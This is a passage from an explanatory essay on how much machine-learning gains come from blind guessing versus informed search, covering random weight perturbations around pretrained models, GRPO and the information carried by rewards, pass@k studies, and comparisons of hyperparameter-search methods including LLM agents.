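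The conclusion depends partly on how one measures the gap. On MNIST, the standard network's error rate was 71.5 per cent under guessing and 41.3 per cent under gradient descent with 30 pictures, and 25.0 and 11.5 per cent with 600. The gap in percentage points shrank by more than half, but guessing made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 pictures and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio rose for all three MNIST networks and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. The networks also had two-valued weights, unlike ordinary networks. Even if guessed networks eventually matched trained ones, nobody could find them by guessing. The walk itself took up to 645 hours on several graphics processors, for networks with at most 152,000 weights.

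### Random changes to a pretrained language model

After pretraining, guessing becomes practical. In *Neural Thickets*, Yulu Gan and Phillip Isola of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) start from the weights θ of a finished language model and add a small random number to each one. They define the solution density as the probability that such a change raises the model's score s on some task by at least m:

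δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here ε is the list of random changes, each typically about 0.001 in size. Gan and Isola measured this probability, which one would expect to be negligible in a space with billions of dimensions, on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, none of 500 random choices of ε left the smallest model at least as good as before, but 64 per cent did so for the largest. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the share was 8 per cent for the smallest model and 60 per cent for the largest.

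The changes that help most on one task tend to hurt on others. Gan and Isola call a neighbourhood with many such changes a thicket, whereas finding an improvement around a small or untrained model is like finding a needle in a haystack.

RandOpt searches the thicket by random guessing. It makes randomly changed copies of the pretrained model, usually 5,000, scores each one on 200 training questions, and keeps the best, usually 50. Those models all answer each new question, and RandOpt returns the most common answer. No guess depends on the result of another, so the search is brute force in the strict sense until the final selection.

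Gan and Isola compared RandOpt with three methods that improve a model step by step: PPO and GRPO, which are standard reinforcement learning methods that use backpropagation, and evolution strategies (ES). The table shows the results, in per cent, for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights.

| Task | Unchanged model | PPO | GRPO | ES | RandOpt, 50 votes | ES, 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
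| Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 | 75.6 |
| GSM8K | 82.9 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 89.5 | 90.2 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 60.6 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 69.9 | 73.7 | 62.0 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 28.7 | 28.0 | 27.9 | 33.1 | 35.4 | 44.7 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 65.9 | 67.7 | 70.8 | 72.0 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| ROCStories (putting sentences in order) | 64.0 | 64.7 | 65.8 | 65.7 | 64.5 | 66.0 |
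| USPTO (classifying chemical reactions) | 27.2 | 40.2 | 51.0 | 45.2 | 43.0 | 46.3 |

RandOpt beats PPO and GRPO on five of the seven tasks. It can also be fast because the machines don't need to communicate during the search. On 200 chips, a run with 2,000 guesses took 3.2 minutes and brought this model to 70 per cent on Countdown.

### How fair the comparison was

The methods were supposed to use equal training compute, which we can check from the published settings. A forward pass takes about 2PL FLOP for a model with P weights and an answer of L tokens (pieces of text), and a backward pass takes about 4PL. RandOpt makes 5,000 × 200 forward passes, for a total of 2.0 million PL FLOP. ES uses the same amount, and PPO uses about 1.1 million. GRPO uses 13 million if its listed batch of 1,024 counts questions, as in the formula in *Neural Thickets*, or 1.6 million if it counts answers. Training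 compute was therefore only approximately equal, but RandOpt didn't have a large compute advantage.

The tuning of the standard methods is a bigger worry. In a side experiment on GSM8K with a 3-billion-weight model, a single GRPO step with a high learning rate reached 83.5 per cent, while the full run of 200 steps at a tenth of that learning rate reached 83.2. On Countdown, GRPO left an 8-billion-weight Llama model at 10.0 per cent, no better than before training. Better settings might well have improved the reinforcement learning results.

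RandOpt also needs 50 times as much compute per answer as PPO and GRPO, whose models answered once. When Gan and Isola gave those models 50 votes too, all three methods reached about 79 per cent on Countdown, which removed more than half of RandOpt's lead. Training one model on the 50 models' answers avoids the extra compute per answer, but this training uses gradient descent. For the 3-billion-weight model, it took about 2 per cent of the compute used in the search, and the resulting model scored 84.3 per cent on GSM8K, against 87.1 for the vote and 79.8 for the unchanged model.

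Part of the improvement has little to do with mathematics. The GSM8K checker accepts answers only in a fixed format, so a model can solve a problem and still be marked wrong. Gan and Isola found that 19.0 percentage points of the 3-billion-weight model's gain came from fixing the format and 12.3 from solving problems it had previously got wrong. This weakens the claim that guessing teaches reasoning. It weakens the comparison with GRPO less, because a large part of GRPO's gain also came from formatting.

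### How much comes from voting

In October 2026, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues raised a more serious challenge in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*. They reproduced the gains and then asked whether these required changing the weights at all. Changing a single block of layers recovered much of the improvement. They then left every weight alone and changed only the model's output.

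Dufour and colleagues added a random positive or negative number to the model's score for each possible next token, using the same numbers for every question, and had the model always pick the token with the highest total. They generated 1,000 sets of these numbers, kept the 50 that did best on 200 questions, and chose final answers by a vote among those 50. This raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent, whereas 1,000 random changes to the weights gave 74.7 and 5,000 gave 80.7. With 5,000 guesses each, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 pairs of model and task.

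They also tested voting without any search. The unchanged model answered each question many times with some randomness, and the most common answer was used as the final one. This scored 77.7 per cent on MATH-500 and 92.1 per cent on Countdown, where RandOpt scored 91.7. *Neural Thickets* had reported only 66.8 per cent on Countdown for the same kind of vote with this model, so the original comparison seems to have greatly understated how well voting performs.

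Selection still matters for weaker models, whose ordinary answers are too unreliable for a vote. With a 1.5-billion-weight model, voting alone peaked at 34.3 per cent on Countdown, while RandOpt reached 37.4. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out real experts near the pretrained weights, and they tested no model larger than 7 billion weights. But RandOpt's headline scores can't show how good any such experts are, because strong models would get most of the gain without them.

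### Where the improving changes are

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (November 2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić looked for single models that improve without the vote. They made 300 random changes at several sizes, kept the 20 that scored best on one set of questions, and tested those on another set. On GSM8K, they found changes that improved 12 of 18 language models. On average, only a fifth of the selected changes still helped on the new questions, so much of the apparent improvement during selection was luck.

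Their explanation starts from the finding that ordinary fine-tuning moves a model's internal state in nearly the same direction whatever the input is. So they trained a much simpler adapter, which adds one fixed list of numbers to the state after each layer. Over 17 tasks and 18 models, the adapter averaged 74.6 per cent, compared with 62.0 for the unchanged models. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method with roughly 100 times as many trainable numbers, averaged 74.5. On this view, the model already has the ability, and adaptation only has to push it into the right state.

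A random change to the weights would then help if it happened to give roughly the right push. For nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language, Gröger and colleagues measured how far they could rescale or rotate a trained push before it lost half its benefit. They then ran the random search on the same behaviours. It found improving changes in 17 per cent of the cases where the push could be altered most, and in none of the quarter of cases where it could be altered least.

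That supports the explanation, although the search usually failed even among the widest regions. The width of a region also can't be the full explanation, because a typical push kept half its benefit when rotated by up to 50 degrees, but a random direction is almost always close to 90 degrees away. Presumably, either random changes to the weights push the internal state in some directions more than others, or much less than half the benefit still counts as an improvement.

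The explanation also fits the results of Dufour and colleagues, because a fixed bonus for each token is a push that doesn't depend on the input, applied at the end of the network.

### Guided search in the same neighbourhood

If good changes are so common, a method that learns from its earlier guesses might have little left to gain. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026) tested this in preliminary experiments with Qwen2.5 models of up to 3 billion weights. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to all the scores so far and uses it to predict the score of any untested change, along with how uncertain that prediction is. It then tries a change that looks promising or informative. To keep the problem manageable, the search used only 64 random directions and one number for the size of the change.

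With 200 tries, Bayesian optimization found single models that mostly matched or slightly beat the best of RandOpt's 1,000. Its clearest advantage was on Countdown, where it raised the smallest model's score from 0.35 to 9.3 per cent, compared with 6.8 per cent for RandOpt. Most of the other differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Random search in the same 64 directions, also with 200 tries, did worse than Bayesian optimization in five of seven settings, so the guidance made the difference, not the smaller search space.

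On MATH-500, Bayesian optimization reached the highest scores on the selection questions but fell below the unchanged model on the test. With 200 questions and an accuracy of 80 per cent, chance alone typically moves a score by about three points, so a search that is good at finding high scores will also find some that are high by luck. In one GSM8K run by Cendra and colleagues, the selection score rose from about 80 to 88 per cent while test accuracy stayed at 68. Using 1,000 selection questions instead of 200 raised test accuracy by about two points.

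When answers are combined by vote, making more guesses can help more than guiding them. On Countdown with the 1.5-billion-weight model, a vote of 20 drawn from RandOpt's 1,000 guesses scored 36.0 per cent, while a vote of 20 drawn from the 200 guided tries scored 31.6 per cent.

Evolution strategies fall between blind guessing and gradient descent. They try random changes, as RandOpt does, but use all the scores to decide where to move before the next batch. Qiu and colleagues applied the method to full language models in 2025 and found that it could rival the leading reinforcement learning methods. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* reduced the computing resources needed for each random change by building it from much smaller matrices, which allows hundreds of thousands of changes per batch.

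*Neural Thickets* comes close to isolating the value of this feedback. ES made about 5,000 guesses, 30 in each of 167 steps, while RandOpt made the same number all at once. When both methods had 50 votes, ES scored higher in 26 of the 42 combinations of model and task, RandOpt scored higher in 15, and they tied in one, so the feedback helped, but not dramatically. When each method gave only one answer, ES also beat both PPO and GRPO in 26 of the 42 combinations, though the doubts about tuning apply here too.

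### What pretraining had already done

RandOpt does not work without pretraining. When Gan and Isola applied it to untrained language models, accuracy stayed near zero at every size. Among pretrained models, it failed on GPT-2 with 0.1 billion weights, gave small gains at 0.5 billion, and gave large gains from about 1.5 billion.

A toy version of the experiment suggests that pretraining has to include varied data for random guessing to help. Gan and Isola tested small networks on continuing curves. They made 1,000 random changes to each network, looking for one that made it continue a straight line well. They found none for an untrained network. A network trained only on straight lines was already nearly perfect, so there was nothing to gain. Only a network trained on many kinds of curve, including waves and steps, had a thicket of good changes around it.

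In real models, the ability appears at different times for different tasks. Gröger and colleagues trained their adapter on copies of OLMo-2-7B saved at various points in pretraining. On the copy saved after 9 billion tokens, the adapter raised text classification accuracy from 57 to 86 per cent. On science questions, it did no better than always giving the most frequent answer until the model had been trained on 105 billion tokens.

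RandOpt's 5,000 guesses on a 7-billion-weight model take at most about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, if every answer runs to the limit of 1,024 tokens. The first stage of OLMo-2-7B's pretraining covered 3.9 trillion tokens and took roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, at about six FLOP per weight per token. Pretraining a model of this kind with gradient descent therefore takes more than 10,000 times as much compute as the guessing that follows.

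Both sides can use these results, but the case for informed search better explains how models acquire their abilities, because the guesses mostly bring out what pretraining put there. Its supporters can argue that guessing works only around weights that gradient descent has found, and that nobody has found such weights by guessing. Supporters of the brute-force view can point out that blind guessing rivals sophisticated methods once a model is large enough, and that good guesses become more common as models grow. Gan and Isola write that in a thicket "gradient-based search, evolutionary algorithms, and brute-force parallel selection all will do".

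It is still an open question how far guessing can go beyond that. RandOpt's gains level off as models get larger and the number of guesses grows. Gan and Isola suggest that further progress may mean leaving the thicket for regions where good solutions are rare again and the search must be more structured.

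## Reinforcement learning as trial and error

Reinforcement learning is the training stage closest to literal trial and error. The standard methods for training models to reason are GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, and its close relatives.

### One GRPO update

Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times, and a program that checks the final answers finds two correct. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation to get the attempt's advantage. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

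Every token in an attempt receives the whole attempt's advantage. Backpropagation computes how each weight affects the logarithm of each token's probability. The training program multiplies these effects by the advantages, averages the results, and uses the average to adjust the weights. This makes tokens in correct attempts more likely and tokens in wrong attempts less likely.

In a toy version, a single weight w sets the probability that the model starts by factoring, p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), and otherwise the model starts by substitution. At w = −1.10, p is 25 per cent. The slope of log p is 1 − p = 0.75, and the slope of log(1 − p) is −p = −0.25. If both correct attempts used factoring and all six wrong ones used substitution, the average push on w is

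(2 × 1.73 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.58 × 0.25)/8 = 0.43

With a learning rate of 0.1, w rises by 0.043 and p goes from 25 to 25.8 per cent. Training repeats this small change over many problems and steps.

GRPO cannot identify which tokens mattered, so it gives an idle remark in a correct attempt as much credit as the decisive step. Averaging corrects most of this. If all eight attempts are equally long and begin with the same word, the upward pushes on that word from the two correct attempts exactly cancel the downward pushes from the six incorrect ones. Over many problems, the pushes on any phrase unrelated to success also cancel.

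The sampling is the blind part of the procedure, since no attempt in the group depends on the result of another. But the attempts come from a pretrained model. A program that picked tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a particular ten-token answer on average once in 10^50 tries, whereas the model in the example succeeded in two of its eight attempts.

The update is also informed, because it follows an estimate of a gradient. The model's success rate is the sum of P(y)r(y) over all possible attempts y, where P is an attempt's probability and r its reward. The gradient of P is P times the gradient of log P, so the gradient of the success rate is the average of r times the gradient of log P over the attempts the model makes. A sample of attempts gives an estimate of that average, and comparing each reward with the group's average reward makes the estimate less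 noisy. Random guessing around a large pretrained model can rival GRPO, as RandOpt showed, but GRPO itself follows this gradient estimate rather than only keeping whatever worked.

### How much information a reward carries

If a share p of attempts succeeds, learning whether one attempt passed conveys on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half of the attempts succeed. It is 0.81 bits at 25 per cent and 0.08 bits at 1 per cent. At a success rate of 1 per cent, 92 per cent of groups of eight contain no correct attempt, so all the advantages are zero and GRPO learns nothing from them.

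Next-word prediction shows the model the right answer at every token. If the model gives the right token a probability of one in 100,000, seeing that token conveys 16.6 bits of information. A pass-or-fail score for a guess at the same token would convey about 0.0002 bits on average.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, applied this comparison to leading models in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimated that a model can gain about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, reasoning attempts often run to more than 10,000 tokens, so the model can gain less than 0.0001 bits per token, and even less on long software tasks, where attempts may run to a million tokens. He concluded that switching from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour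 of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000, and that the problem gets worse as tasks get longer.

Ord's figures support the brute-force view, because they imply that companies use an enormous amount of computation to get each small piece of feedback. His best guess about why the method still works so well was that it teaches narrow skills in depth and sacrifices breadth. DeepMind's game-playing programs had become superhuman at single Atari games, but training on one game usually impeded learning another.

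One reply is that trainers can choose problems of suitable difficulty. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, left a problem out of an update if every attempt at it got the same score, and permanently removed it once the model solved it in 90 per cent of attempts. Both changes raised the success rate that training could eventually reach. Self-play adjusts difficulty automatically, because a program that plays against an equal wins about as often as it loses. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model has no correct attempts to reinforce on the problems that most need new reasoning, which is a reason to train it on easier ones first.

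Another response is to give each attempt more than one score. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO in which a second model scores each step of the reasoning, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. This gives more frequent feedback, but *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) notes that such graders also take compute. Ord doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from partial credit.

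The most important reply is that some bits are more useful than others. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, notes that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, which would be nearly impossible in pretraining. Its explanation is that most of what pretraining teaches, such as the exact wording of a passage, is irrelevant to any particular task, while a reward carries information only about success. Ord had allowed for this in his caveats. The post accepts his arithmetic and concludes that reinforcement learning can make only changes that need few bits, and so could never teach a model a language from scratch.

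In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each. The rewards for those 1.6 million attempts carried at most 1.6 million bits, or only about 200 kilobytes. But in the experiment that trained just 13 numbers, 26 bytes were enough for a high score in school mathematics. Ord's calculation therefore limits how much reinforcement learning can teach a model without limiting how much the model's scores can rise.

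### New abilities or more reliable ones

If rewards carry so little information, reinforcement learning may only make a model more likely to do what it could already do. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, at least one of k succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. A solution that turns up in 1 per cent of attempts hardly affects pass@1, but it has a 92 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 256 attempts.

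Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models, known as base models, caught up and then overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another run, training raised the share of training problems solved on a single attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

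Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base model's correct answers were just lucky guesses. They read its reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller test. Within 64 attempts, the base model solved all 29 problems where training had turned a wrong answer into a right one.

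Training can narrow a model's range because it makes methods that rarely work even less likely to be tried. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30 per cent of attempts and another in 2 per cent. If training raises the first figure to 90 per cent and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises from 16 to 45 per cent, but pass@256 falls from almost 100 to 50 per cent. By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, improved results at every k.

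They left open whether much longer training would change the result. Khatri and colleagues describe one attempt at longer training, the 2025 ProRL study. In it, Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), and they reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model.

Results from 2026 suggest that both sides were right about different tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion weights on mathematics and tested it with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On most mathematics tests, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell. But on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, both rose, pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. The training data also mattered. Adding 5,000 programming problems reversed the direction of the change on a set of programming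 contest questions.

They also compared the methods the models used on 240 questions. The trained model used fewer methods per question, but 12.7 per cent of its answers used a method absent from the base model's 16 attempts. This is weak evidence that those methods were new, because a method the base model uses 5 per cent of the time has a 44 per cent chance of not appearing in 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues proved that changing only how often a model chooses each of its existing strategies can widen or narrow the range of problems it solves within a given number of attempts.

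Chess allows a more direct test, because researchers can compute the probability that a model gives to every legal move. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on human games and then on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already ranked highly. On harder puzzles, it more often moved a correct move from a probability below 5 per cent into the model's top three, but it also more often raised the probability of a wrong move that the model already ranked first.

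In language models, most of the improvement from reinforcement learning comes from a small number of token choices. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a base model answer problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. Wherever its first choice of token differed from the trained model's, they used the trained model's choice, which replaced about 4 per cent of tokens. The base model alone scored 10.0 per cent, the combination 18.4 and the trained model 19.3. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35 per cent of the gain. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5 per cent of the problems and the trained model 61.4, so a model can get most of the gain in accuracy without losing as much variety in its answers as the trained model did.

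The evidence that reinforcement learning adds new abilities looks strongest when a model has to use tools. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested a model on questions that need two searches, with the second depending on the result of the first. The base model solved 77 of 100 questions within 64 attempts. After reinforcement learning it solved 81, and after training on expert solutions to the same practice problems it solved 73.

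Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught the agent to do new things, but the agent solved only five questions that the base model couldn't, and it failed one that the base model could solve. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. On mathematics, which was not part of the training, the agent gained three problems and lost three. Its advantage over a model trained to imitate experts is more convincing, because it solved nine questions that the other model couldn't and failed only one that the other model could solve.

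Whether an ability counts as new depends partly on how many attempts one allows. If training raises a method's success rate from one in a million attempts to one in ten, the base model could already use the method, but succeeded too rarely for it to be useful. In these experiments, reinforcement learning mostly searched among responses that pretraining had made at least slightly likely. The experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, so they don't show how far much longer training could take a larger model.

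### When random rewards help

In 2025 researchers found that a model can improve even if its rewards are random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty graders, reports that correct rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, by 29.1 points, while random rewards raised it by 21.4. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the Qwen model's gains mostly disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems, so the MATH-500 result is not enough to show that the trial-and-error part of training is nearly irrelevant.

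Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must have another source. One possible explanation is clipping, a rule in GRPO that ignores further updates to a token once its probability has changed by more than a set fraction. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops gaining at 0.012, while a token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches its upper limit of 1.08, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Random upward and downward updates therefore do not cancel, and the model's existing tendencies grow stronger. Qwen2.5-Math already tends to reason in the style of computer code, which helps it on these problems.

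A second explanation is that the model had seen the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems from the first 60 per cent of each, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a test the model could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

Other researchers think the clipping effect is too small to matter and the strength of the starting model decides the outcome, since some models outside the Qwen family improve too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) holds that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change how concentrated the model's choices are. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping rules.

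*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the prompt matters as well. One experiment replaced the mathematics problems with strings of random tokens and kept the rewards random. The outcome depended strongly on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper proposes that the instruction prompts useful behaviour, which random updates then sometimes reinforce.

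In all of these explanations, the improvement comes from what the model already had before reinforcement learning began. So a higher score on an old benchmark doesn't show that a model learned from its rewards.

### How predictable the gains are

If reinforcement learning were undirected trial and error, nobody could say in advance what a larger run would achieve. Khatri and colleagues wrote that the field's methods were still "more art than science", and spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours trying to change that. They described each run by the formula

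R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R is the share of attempts that succeed on held-out problems, R₀ its starting value and C the compute used so far. A is the ceiling that the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, a run that has used three times C_mid has made 90 per cent of its gain.

The ScaleRL recipe combines the best existing methods for reinforcement learning. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion weights, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the rest. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours stayed accurate up to 45,000 hours. Based on three repeated runs, the uncertainty in the ceiling, the level at which the curve predicts performance will flatten out, was about 0.02.

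In comparisons between recipes that changed one choice at a time, the loss function and numerical precision had large effects on the ceiling. Precision matters because one program writes the attempts and another computes the gradients, and rounding errors make the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches and longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Most other choices, such as how to normalise the advantages, mainly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling.

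The choices also interact. When Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from the finished recipe, the performance ceiling hardly moved, and most of the loss was in efficiency. Some methods that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones, so choosing methods by their results in small trials would sometimes be a mistake. The researchers could identify those cases by fitting a curve to the early results.

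These forecasts only extend a run already under way to two or three times its compute, and the test problems come from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues forecast other skills by fitting curves to 200 steps and extending them to 350, nearly twice the compute. The forecasts held for mathematics but were less reliable for programming and planning. They also found that the formula with a ceiling and one in which each doubling of compute brings the same improvement often fit the early data equally well, so early results may not show whether a ceiling is near.

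Other work connects the results of reinforcement learning to choices made before it starts. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, a lower pretraining loss reliably predicted a higher score after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more data also improved faster. They saw the same pattern in a language model with a billion weights trained on mathematics. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in compute, as they do in pretraining.

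Predictable gains can still take a lot of compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published results to estimate that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the benefit of using 100 times more compute per answer. In an online version of the essay, *How well does RL scale*, he also estimated that a gain as large as that between successive GPT generations would take about a million times more compute for reinforcement learning. The research group Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. Ord's estimates are rough because they both depend on a few data points from early reasoning models.

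### The share of compute

Reinforcement learning began as a small addition to pretraining. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. The compute used for reinforcement learning then rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, with a similar increase between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4. If a company used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as R1-Zero and the same amount of pretraining, reinforcement learning would make up about 27 per cent of the combined total.

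Shen and colleagues used their chess results to calculate the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The share for reinforcement learning rose with the budget, from about 20 per cent for a model with 50 million weights to 28 per cent for one with 680 million. When budgets were small, starting reinforcement learning earlier in pretraining didn't help, because starting from a weaker model reduced performance more than the extra practice improved it. These percentages maximise success on a single attempt. For success within 16 attempts, the larger models often gained more from further pretraining than from the same compute used for reinforcement learning.

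## Experiments on how training recipes are found

Gradient descent sets a network's weights but not its training recipe. Backpropagation rarely helps researchers choose a recipe, because some settings change only in whole steps (a network can't have 8.3 layers) and others show their effect only after training. In practice, each candidate recipe needs its own training run, which returns one noisy score.

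### From grid search to AI agents

Grid search picks a few values for each setting and tries every combination. With 14 settings and three values each, that means about 4.8 million runs (3^14). At five minutes a run, they would take one chip 45 years.

Random search picks a value for every setting at random. In 2012 James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio found that it produced neural networks at least as good as those from grid search in a small fraction of the computing time. This works because usually only a few settings matter much. If the learning rate matters and a second setting doesn't, nine runs on a three-by-three grid test only three learning rates, while nine random runs test nine. However many settings there are, sixty random recipes have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the best 5 per cent, since 1 − 0.95^60 is 0.954.

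Ameet Talwalkar's group at Carnegie Mellon University reported a similar result for architectures in 2019. Random search did about as well as leading architecture-search methods. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) still calls random search a "surprisingly strong baseline" when the number of settings is moderate. These results support the brute-force view of recipe search, but people choose the ranges, and even the best 5 per cent of a badly chosen range may be poor.

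One form of Bayesian optimization, the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), divides past runs into a good group and the rest, and looks for values that are common in the good group and rare in the rest. Suppose four of the five good runs used a learning rate between 0.02 and 0.05, but only three of the other 15 did. That range is four times as common among the good runs (80 per cent against 20), so TPE will favour it.

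CMA-ES, a relative of the evolution strategies that researchers use on weights, samples candidates from a normal distribution centred on one recipe. After each batch of runs, it moves the centre towards the better candidates and widens the distribution in the directions that worked. TPE and CMA-ES have no information about what a learning rate is, whereas a language-model agent can use what it learned about neural networks in pretraining. The agent can also read the training program and rewrite any part of it, so nobody has to list the settings in advance.

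### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a system in which an agent improves the training of a small language model. The agent edits the 630-line training program, which then trains a model for five minutes and measures its error on text the model has not seen. If the error is lower than the best so far, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version and tries something else.

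*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes cut training time by 11 per cent when applied to a somewhat larger model. This second test matters because some changes will look helpful by luck in 700 noisy runs. Tobias Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, tried the system on his company's data and reported a 19 per cent gain after 37 experiments overnight.

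We can't tell much about how informed the search was from its success rate of about 3 per cent, even though a rate that low looks like trial and error. If recipes were independent random draws, the nth would beat all the earlier ones with probability 1/n, so 700 draws would produce about seven new records on average. The search found 20, which is well above that. However, a program that made small random changes to the best version so far might also find more than seven.

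Critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the automated tuning that companies such as Google and Microsoft had used for years. Karpathy answered that the older architecture searches were "totally useless by comparison", because his system used "an *actual* LLM writing arbitrary code, learning from previous experiments". He expected all the leading laboratories to do the same, with groups of agents tuning small models and moving the best ideas to larger ones. The methods do differ, but only a comparison on the same task can show whether his produces better recipes.

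### Nine methods on one task

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues ran that comparison on Karpathy's own task in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026). The model had about 50 million weights, and each training run lasted five minutes. Each method got three 24-hour searches on one chip, each with a different random seed. The 24 hours did not include the time language models spent choosing what to try.

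Four of the nine methods were classical: random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC, which predicts scores with a large set of decision trees. Two were versions of LLAMBO, which uses a language model to predict scores within a Bayesian search. Another two were versions of Karpathy's agent. One could only choose values for 14 settings, which a program had extracted from the training code, and the other could rewrite the code. The ninth was Centaur, a hybrid of CMA-ES and a language model. Most tests used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, and some used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then one of the strongest models.

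The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode a byte of new text, so lower is better. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the best scores from the three attempts, and the share of runs that crashed because the model did not fit in memory.

| Method | Score | Variation | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.991 | – | – |
| Agent limited to 14 settings, Qwen 27B | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |
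| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO (faithful version), Qwen 27B | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 48% |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen 27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
| Code-editing agent, Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
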